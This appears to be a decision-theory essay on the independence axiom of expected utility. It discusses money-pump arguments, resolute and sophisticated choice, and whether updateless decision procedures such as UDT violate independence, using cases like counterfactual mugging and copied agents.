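This argument adds only two modest premises to the earlier ones. The first is that someone who strictly prefers one option to another would still prefer it with some small loss attached. The second is that replacing each outcome of a prospect with a better, equally likely one improves the prospect. Even Buchak accepts a dominance principle stronger than the second.

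*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) turns the coin toss into a full *money pump*, in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew what offers were coming. Before the toss, the agent can pay a dollar to receive the free options and get no further offers. If it refuses, the offers after the toss cost two dollars each. It foresees that it would accept them and pay two dollars for the same chances, so it pays one dollar now. Whatever happens, it ends up a dollar poorer than if it had refused every offer. The book explicitly states the assumption that what is rational at a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach.

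These arguments show most directly that mixing two lotteries with a third should not *reverse* a preference. Under Jensen's axiom, mixing also cannot turn a preference into a tie. Gustafsson illustrates the difference with an agent who values a lottery at its chance of a good outcome minus its chance of a "cancelling" one, or at 0 if the difference is negative. This agent prefers a good outcome to a neutral one, but mixing each half and half with a cancelling outcome makes both worth 0. The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing never reverses them, but no expected utility function represents them.

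Gustafsson excludes ties by also assuming completeness, transitivity and a stronger dominance principle. The case for the independence axiom that a representation theorem needs is therefore weaker than the case against the Allais preferences.

### Risks already borne

All of these arguments assume that the agent ignores the 0.89 chance of a million once that chance has passed. Machina objects that someone who violates independence has no reason to ignore it. In *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Gul and Lantto (1990) report his view that a risk the agent has borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still affects the value of what remains. At the second stage, his agent still compares the whole lotteries, valued at 0.6 and 0.592, and takes the million, so its later preference agrees with its plan.

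A choice can plausibly depend on chance events that have already happened. Suppose a parent tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, and the older child wins. A parent who considered only what was still possible would have the same reason to toss again, and would never hand over the treat, so a sensible parent takes the first toss into account.

Hammond could describe the same behaviour by making "after a fair toss" part of the outcome. Machina's description implies the same choice, but it keeps the original outcomes and drops the premise that only the rest of the decision tree matters.

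Still, letting the past count without limit makes it hard to say what the agent prefers at a given moment. Gul and Lantto propose a limit. If an option is among the best at the start and is still available later, it should still be among the best, provided that everything available later was also available at the start. This lets the agent take the million in the two-stage tree, because the 10/11 gamble was not one of the lotteries available at the start.

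The condition does exclude the agent who squares probabilities, for whom an outcome with utility 0.25 is as good as an even chance of the best or worst outcome. Suppose the agent can take the sure outcome now, or toss a coin that gives it the even-chance gamble on heads and a choice between the gamble and the sure outcome on tails. If it plans to take the sure outcome on tails, its plan is an even mixture of the two options, which is worth only about 0.19. So once it tosses the coin, it can carry out a best plan only by choosing the gamble on tails, even though the sure outcome was among the best options at the start.

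Gul and Lantto prove that their condition is equivalent to betweenness for agents who maximize continuous preferences that respect dominance. It is also equivalent to being able to mix parts of equally good plans. For example, if "drive if it rains, bike if it is sunny" and "take the bus if it rains, walk if it is sunny" are both best, so is "drive if it rains, walk if it is sunny". A moderate demand on sequences of choices thus supports part of independence but still allows theories such as disappointment aversion.

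According to Hill (2020), theorists have misstated the principle of dynamic consistency, and a better version removes the conflict with non-expected utility. An earlier draft, Hill (2013), explains that the relevant contingencies are those the agent envisages and plans for, not those a theorist selects. In the two-stage tree, however, the agent foresees the first stage. So the reply can help only if someone who prefers P to Q in a direct choice need not rank the corresponding plans the same way.

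### The cost of being resolute

A resolute agent carries out the better plan in every tree, so nobody can exploit it by waiting for it to change its mind. *Money-Pump Arguments* nevertheless rejects resoluteness as a defence. Elliott Thornley summarized the book's objection as a dilemma in a comment on the 2026 forum post *On The Independence Axiom*. If the resolute agent still prefers the gamble when it takes the million, it acts against its own preferences. If it has come to prefer the million, it has changed its preferences, and changing them doesn't defend the original ones.

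The post's author replied that the agent's preference was always about the whole course of events and never changed. This is close to Machina's position, and it avoids the dilemma if the preference for the gamble applies only when no 0.89 chance of a million came before it. But then we can no longer ask which of two options the agent prefers without saying what came before them.

*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute agent but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, suggesting that rational action is a local rather than a global matter. If that is right, the sophisticated agent who pays to remove an option may be unlucky in its preferences without being irrational. The dispute is then about whether rationality applies to single choices or to whole plans, which a decision tree cannot settle.

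### The claim about growth rates

*On The Independence Axiom* argues that satisfying independence is sufficient for avoiding money pumps but not necessary, since resolute agents avoid them too. Its example is *ergodicity economics*, a programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters, in which agents maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. The post claims that these agents are resolute and violate independence.

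Suppose a repeated bet on a fair coin adds 50% to the stake or takes away 40%. Someone who stakes everything each time increases their *expected* wealth by 5% per round. But one win and one loss multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so in the long run they almost certainly lose nearly everything. If they stake a quarter of their wealth each time, a win and a loss multiply it by 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125, and no other fraction gives faster long-run growth.

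Commenters pointed out that someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth makes the same choice and satisfies independence. This person doesn't need to be resolute, because a quarter is the best stake at every round, whatever happened before, so re-evaluating the plan never gives a reason to change it. One commenter asked for a case where someone re-evaluating the plan would prefer something else, but the growth maximizer would stick to the plan anyway. The post's argument requires such a case.

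The author replied that the two agents differ when gains and losses add to wealth rather than multiply it. The growth maximizer then cares only about the average gain, while the logarithmic agent remains cautious. For example, with a wealth of 100, the growth maximizer would accept an even chance of losing 50 or gaining 60, and the logarithmic agent would refuse it. But maximizing expected wealth also satisfies independence. A violation can arise only when the growth maximizer ranks mixtures that involve both additive and multiplicative processes.

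The author claims that in such mixtures the common part can determine which rule applies and so reverse a preference, but the post gives no formula for these mixtures. One commenter asked what the agent should do if it doesn't yet know which kind of bet it will face, and got no answer. Another thought that the theory violates completeness instead, since no single transformation of wealth suits both kinds of bet. The author also says that the agent cares about the process as well as the distribution of final wealth. In that case the agent isn't ranking lotteries over wealth, so it doesn't violate independence for those lotteries. The growth maximizer is therefore a poor example of a resolute violator, and the rank-dependent agent in the two-stage tree is a better one.

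The post also claimed that sophisticated agents are immune to money pumps. Thornley pointed out that, on the usual definition, an agent who pays to remove an option it could have declined for free has been pumped. The author agreed and added a note. Another commenter described an endless series of offers that would ruin a sophisticated agent, but only if each new offer surprised the agent. An expected-utility maximizer with the same beliefs would lose money too.

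### What an observer can represent

Despite these arguments, the rank-dependent agent's direct choices between lotteries still determine a cardinal utility function u, whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. How far u describes its behaviour in decision trees depends on which of the three it is.

The resolute agent always gets the available lottery with the highest V, so one function on lotteries describes all its behaviour, as long as the observer looks at complete plans. This matters for updateless procedures, which also choose a plan at the start and keep to it. Someone who saw only the second stage would measure the wrong utilities. In a direct choice, the agent values a million the same as a 0.775 chance of 5 million, because 0.775² is about 0.6. If it has first faced a 0.89 chance of a million and not won, it needs about a 0.966 chance of 5 million to give up a sure million,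 because it still evaluates the whole lottery.

For the sophisticated agent, the second-stage choice gives the right utilities, but no function on lotteries predicts which lottery the agent ends up with in every tree. It chooses P over Q in a direct choice but ends up with Q in the two-stage tree, even though the same lotteries are available. To predict the result, an observer must also know the order of the choices. If the agent satisfied independence, the same u would describe its plans and its later choices, and the observer could ignore both the order of the choices and the branches that did not occur.

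## Whether updateless procedures violate independence

A resolute agent carries out a plan that it made earlier. An *updateless* procedure follows the best plan even if the agent never made one. A *policy* is a plan that assigns an action to every possible observation. Each policy leads to a lottery over outcomes, given the prior probabilities the agent held before observing anything. The procedure finds the policy with the best lottery and takes the action that policy assigns to the actual observation. It doesn't re-evaluate the policy after the observation.

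Wei Dai introduced the idea on the forum LessWrong in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which asks how an AI that knows its own source code should choose an output. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post did not yet use the name *updateless decision theory* (UDT). McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the procedure as a formula. The expected utility of a policy f is the sum, over every way E that things could go, of

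M(f, E) × U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent needs to find the best policy only once, and can then look up its action for any observation.

Defined this way, UDT ranks policies by expected utility, so its ranking satisfies independence. Some writers nevertheless argue that updateless agents violate the axiom, or at least have no reason to satisfy it.

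### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) gives the best-known test case. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks you for $100. After tails, it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. (Nesov's version swaps heads and tails.) You learn all this only after the coin has landed heads, and you will never meet Omega again.

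| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Paying has an expected value of $4,950 under the prior, but after heads it costs $100 and gains nothing. UDT still pays at that point. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories refuse, although both would have favoured agreeing beforehand to pay.

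This does not violate independence, which applies only when both mixtures contain the same third lottery. It can look like a violation because the payer would rather keep $100 than lose it, yet prefers the mixture containing the loss when each outcome is mixed half and half with "whatever happens after tails". But "whatever happens after tails" is $10,000 in the mixture with the loss and nothing in the other, so the two policies have no part in common.

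We can create a common part by fixing what happens after tails:

| After tails | Expected gain from paying | Expected gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 under either policy | $4,950 | $5,000 |
| Nothing under either policy | −$50 | $0 |
| $10,000 only for those who would pay | $4,950 | $0 |

An updateless agent who maximizes expected money refuses to pay in the first two rows, as independence requires. It pays only in the last row, where the axiom doesn't apply.

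What the payer gives up is the practice of evaluating each branch by itself. In an ordinary decision tree, a policy's expected utility is

½·u(result after heads) + ½·u(result after tails),

and the choice after heads affects only the first term. The agent gets the highest total by making each term as high as possible, which is also what it would do if it updated on the coin. With Omega, the choice after heads affects both terms. Hammond's premise that an agent should treat the rest of the tree as the whole problem therefore costs an expected-utility maximizer nothing in ordinary trees, but it can be expensive when there is a predictor.

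A symmetric version of the problem removes the risk. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if you would have paid after the opposite result. Always paying gains $9,900 for certain, and always refusing gains nothing. Yet in each branch, refusing saves $100 and changes nothing else there. Even an agent who rejects independence can see that always paying is better.

*On The Independence Axiom* treats updating and independence as formally the same, because both involve evaluating one branch without regard to the others. A commenter replied that UDT violates only "common sense independence" and still satisfies the axiom when choosing a policy, with a utility function that is "just not over the same stuff". The post's author accepted that a UDT agent could satisfy independence over policies. The commenter's defense also works with the usual outcomes, though, because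 the payer can still assign utilities to amounts of money. If the policies themselves were the outcomes, any numerical ranking of them would trivially count as expected utility.

In the same discussion, the author separated two questions: how to value a probability distribution over outcomes, and how to work out which distribution an action leads to. Whether the agent updates is a further matter, and it too can vary independently of how the agent values lotteries:

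| How the agent values lotteries | If it updates on heads | If it is updateless |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money | refuses | pays (policy worth $4,950) |
| Rank-dependent, squaring probabilities, with utility equal to money | refuses | pays (policy worth $2,425) |
| Worst possible result | refuses | refuses (paying is worth −$100) |

An agent can therefore pay Omega with or without satisfying independence, and an updateless agent need not pay at all.

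### Copies in the same world

An earlier argument concerns *indexical* uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where or when one is in the world. In Dai (2009), *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives them vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, with A and B equally likely. Since the two of you think alike, you will press the same button.

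| Button | Original gets | Copy gets | Chance that at least one is immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 1/2 |
| B | B | B | 1/2 |
| C | A | B | 1 |

Let p be the probability that you are the original. We can then treat the situation as a lottery that gives the original's vaccine with probability p and the copy's with probability 1 − p. You would rather the original got B if the copy gets A, and A if the copy gets B. Changing the common part of the lottery, the copy's vaccine, therefore reverses your preference about the original's vaccine, which independence forbids.

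Samuelson's argument from mutual exclusiveness doesn't apply here, because the original and the copy both exist and the value of each one's vaccine depends on which vaccine the other gets. No separate values for the two vaccines can add up to the value of the pair. If they could, the two mixed pairs would have the same total value as the two matching pairs, because they contain the same vaccines for each person. But the mixed pairs each give a chance of 1, while the matching pairs each give a chance of 1/2.

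One commenter recast the example as a game in which two players win a prize if they press buttons with different numbers, and asked what was interesting about it. Another said that each location should count as a different state of the world. Dai had already considered describing each outcome as what happens to both people. Under that description, pressing a button has the same consequences whether you are the original or the copy, so the probability of being the original no longer matters.

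With outcomes described this way, expected utility gives the right answer, because button C always leads to success and the other two buttons lead to it half the time. Independence is no longer violated. The example is still a good argument against assigning a utility to "I get vaccine A" and for choosing a policy that covers both rooms.

In the comments, Nesov extended Dai's point to every kind of uncertainty, arguing that agents in different possible worlds can in effect trade. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents comes to exist. Each could produce 1 unit of what it values itself, or 3 units of what the other values. The expected amount of what each agent values is 0.5 units if both produce for themselves and 1.5 units if both produce for each other. Nesov concluded that independence is only an approximation, which fails once agents can reason well about worlds that didn't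 happen.

A commenter objected that this is the prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds, and that Nesov had not explained what would make the agents cooperate. Even if they do cooperate, Nesov's calculation compares joint strategies by their expected utilities, so it supports evaluating a strategy as a whole but not abandoning expected utility.

In a 2026 reply to *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai recalled that this exchange had informed UDT, which he wrote up two months after it. In that write-up, he kept expected utility for uncertainty about mathematical facts, such as a distant digit of pi, and called it a "temporary placeholder". As far as Dai knows, what should replace it is still an open problem.

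### Caring about worlds that did not happen

Garrabrant's objection is broader. In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, he wrote that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Updateless agents don't stop caring about those worlds, so he thinks these arguments give them no reason to satisfy independence. He added that rational agents may have a utility function but don't need one.

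On this view, UDT could take any complete and transitive ranking of lotteries and choose the policy that leads to the highest-ranked lottery. Garrabrant illustrates this with a married couple, Alice and Bob, who must choose between Atlanta and Boston. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and together they would choose Boston. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like best. If the offer comes, they will take it. If it doesn't, they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob already had a high chance of getting the outcome he likes best.

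Suppose the couple rank lotteries by the geometric mean of their two expected utilities:

| | Alice | Bob | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.346 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| California | 0.4 | 1 | 0.632 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.608 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.4 | 0.88 | 0.593 |

This case, unlike counterfactual mugging, is a real violation of independence, because both policies contain the same 80% chance of California and no predictor makes that part depend on whether the couple would choose Atlanta or Boston.

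Nobody can exploit the couple by offering to switch them to Boston for a penny once the job offer falls through, because they still prefer the policy that sends them to Atlanta. They also escape Gustafsson's argument, in which someone pays a dollar whether a coin lands heads or tails. An updateless agent compares all its policies before the toss, so it would choose never paying over paying in both cases. Garrabrant adds that the couple need not have planned for losing the job. If they had accepted the job in California and lost it overnight, they could ask what they would have chosen had they considered that possibility, and still move to Atlanta.

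An agent can care about unrealized worlds in two ways. It can keep giving weight to what happens in them when it chooses, as someone who pays Omega does. It can also let what happens in them change the relative value of outcomes in the actual world, as Alice and Bob do. Updatelessness requires only the first, and an agent who maximizes expected utility over policies does this while satisfying independence.

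A commenter told Garrabrant that it seemed crazy to base an action on something the action cannot affect. Garrabrant answered that in cases like counterfactual mugging, an agent can still affect the worlds where it observed something different. He thinks that anyone persuaded by the usual kind of argument for independence should also be persuaded to update, and would then want to change their own decision procedure.

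That doesn't follow if we weaken the premise so that it requires an agent to ignore an unrealized branch only when its present choice makes no difference to what happens there. The agent can then pay Omega, because whether it would pay after heads determines what it gets after tails. But moving to Atlanta or Boston makes no difference to the world where the couple live in California, so under the weakened premise they must choose as if California had never been possible. Since ordinary decision trees contain no predictors, Hammond's derivation of independence still works with this premise. Alice and Bob can reject it because they care about fairness across possible worlds, but being updateless doesn't require them to.

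Benja Fallenstein argued in 2012 that independence applies to an agent who chooses among complete plans. Fallenstein imagined a genie that examines every plan in advance and picks the best. If one experimental result would make a plan look better, and the other would make it look no worse, the genie should already prefer the plan. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that a genie outside time is the wrong model for an agent who makes decisions one after another. But a commenter pointed out that updateless procedures are outside time in the same way.

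For Alice and Bob, Boston looks better than Atlanta if one considers only the case without an offer, and the choice makes no difference if there is an offer. Fallenstein's principle therefore favours Boston. But the principle assumes that they should judge the no-offer case without considering California, and the couple deny this, so Garrabrant's diagnosis is right here.

Another commenter equated independence with treating a gamble over gambles as a single gamble with the same overall chances. These requirements are different, since Alice and Bob care only about the overall chances but still violate independence.

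Their kind of updatelessness has a practical drawback. With these utilities, they should move to Atlanta if the chance of California was above 25%, and to Boston if it was below. So they have to remember how likely the California offer was, even after they learn it will not come. An agent who satisfies independence needs such information only when its choice affects the other branch.

### A single choice of policy

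Nesov later reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. Expected-utility theorems require an agent's preferences among many lotteries to be consistent with each other. An updateless agent with a fixed prior makes only one decision, the choice of a policy, so there is no second decision for it to be consistent with. Nesov argues that asking what the agent would choose from a smaller set of policies means imagining that someone suddenly prohibits the rest and that the agent updates on this, which never happens.

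This is a good objection to treating coherence among actions as evidence that an updateless agent maximizes expected utility, but it doesn't show that the agent lacks preferences among lotteries it will never face. Anyone who programs the agent before knowing its prior or its options has to supply a rule that works for many sets of policies, and we can ask whether that rule satisfies independence.

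A single choice can also be incompatible with expected utility, even when there is no other choice for it to conflict with. Suppose the parent who would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright pays a penny for the toss. If utility depends only on who gets the treat and how much money the parent has, and more money is always better, then no utility function fits this choice.

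Nesov himself does not think the argument refutes expected utility. He thinks any decision theory should include some form of coherence. In his view, updatelessness lacks one, and the usual case for expected utility relies on updating where it shouldn't, so neither can be used to refute the other until both are repaired.

### Which updateless agents have a cardinal utility

Whether an agent has a cardinal utility function depends on how it ranks the lotteries or acts that its policies lead to, not on whether it is updateless. Given preferences over enough lotteries, expected-utility maximizers and most rank-dependent agents have a cardinal u. Alice and Bob have two utility functions, and an updateless version of the diner who wants an even chance of steak may have only a ranking.

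*Maxmin* agents, who judge an act by its lowest expected utility across a set of probabilities, violate independence and keep a cardinal u. For them, being updateless makes a difference even without predictors. Consider the urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or black. The table gives the lowest chance of winning a prize under each policy:

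| Policy if the ball is not yellow | If yellow pays nothing | If yellow also wins the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 0 | 2/3 |

Both policies have the same outcome if the ball is yellow, but changing that outcome reverses the agent's preference between them. Suppose yellow wins the prize and the ball turns out not to be yellow. An agent that updates every probability in its set now thinks the chance of red is at least 1/3, while the chance of black could be 0, so it bets on red. An updateless agent follows the better policy and bets on black.

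Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* for agents whose environment may be too complex to model exactly. The framework combines this kind of worst-case evaluation with the choice of whole policies. In the discussion of *On The Independence Axiom*, a commenter reported that the researcher Abram Demski was open to giving up both continuity and independence for a similar approach. Giving up independence in this way does not necessarily mean giving up cardinal utility.

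### What one policy reveals

Someone who pays Omega reveals a little about their utilities. With the utility of their present wealth set to 0, *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* gives the condition for paying as

0.5·U(−$100) + 0.5·U(+$10,000) > 0.

Losing $100 must therefore lower utility by less than gaining $10,000 raises it. If we rescale the utilities so that losing $100 has utility 0 and gaining $10,000 has utility 1, keeping one's present wealth must have a utility below 0.5. But we derived this bound by assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. An agent that squares probabilities pays Omega only if keeping its present wealth has a utility below 0.25.

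The inference also depends on the agent's prior. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent assigns probability q to meeting No-mega and 1 − q to meeting Omega. Paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q), and refusing is worth $10,000 × q. An agent who cares only about expected money refuses if q is above about 0.33. An observer who didn't know the agent's prior might wrongly conclude that the agent was unusually reluctant to lose $100.

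A policy with more branches can reveal far more about an agent's utilities. Suppose an agent will face one of 99 equally likely choices, each between a certain holiday at a lake and a gamble between a holiday in the Alps and staying at home. The chance of the Alps is 1% in the first choice, 2% in the second, and so on up to 99%. An expected-utility maximizer who values the Alps at 1, the lake at 0.9 and home at 0 takes the lake when that chance is below 90% and the gamble when it is above. Its policy shows that the lake's utility is between 0.89 and 0.91. A single choice of policy can therefore measure the agent's utilities almost as precisely as a series of separate questions.

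This works because independence lets the observer interpret the agent's choice in each branch separately. An updateless agent who squares probabilities and gives the lake a utility of 0.64 would, in a direct choice, take any gamble with more than an 80% chance of the Alps. Faced with all 99 possibilities at once, it chooses the lake in every one. Even accepting only the 99% gamble would lower the policy's value from 0.64 to about 0.6399, because the agent would no longer be certain of at least the lake. An observer who assumed expected utility would conclude that the lake was worth at least 0.99. To discover the mistake, the observer would need to know how the agent chooses in a different problem, such as one that offers only the 90% gamble.
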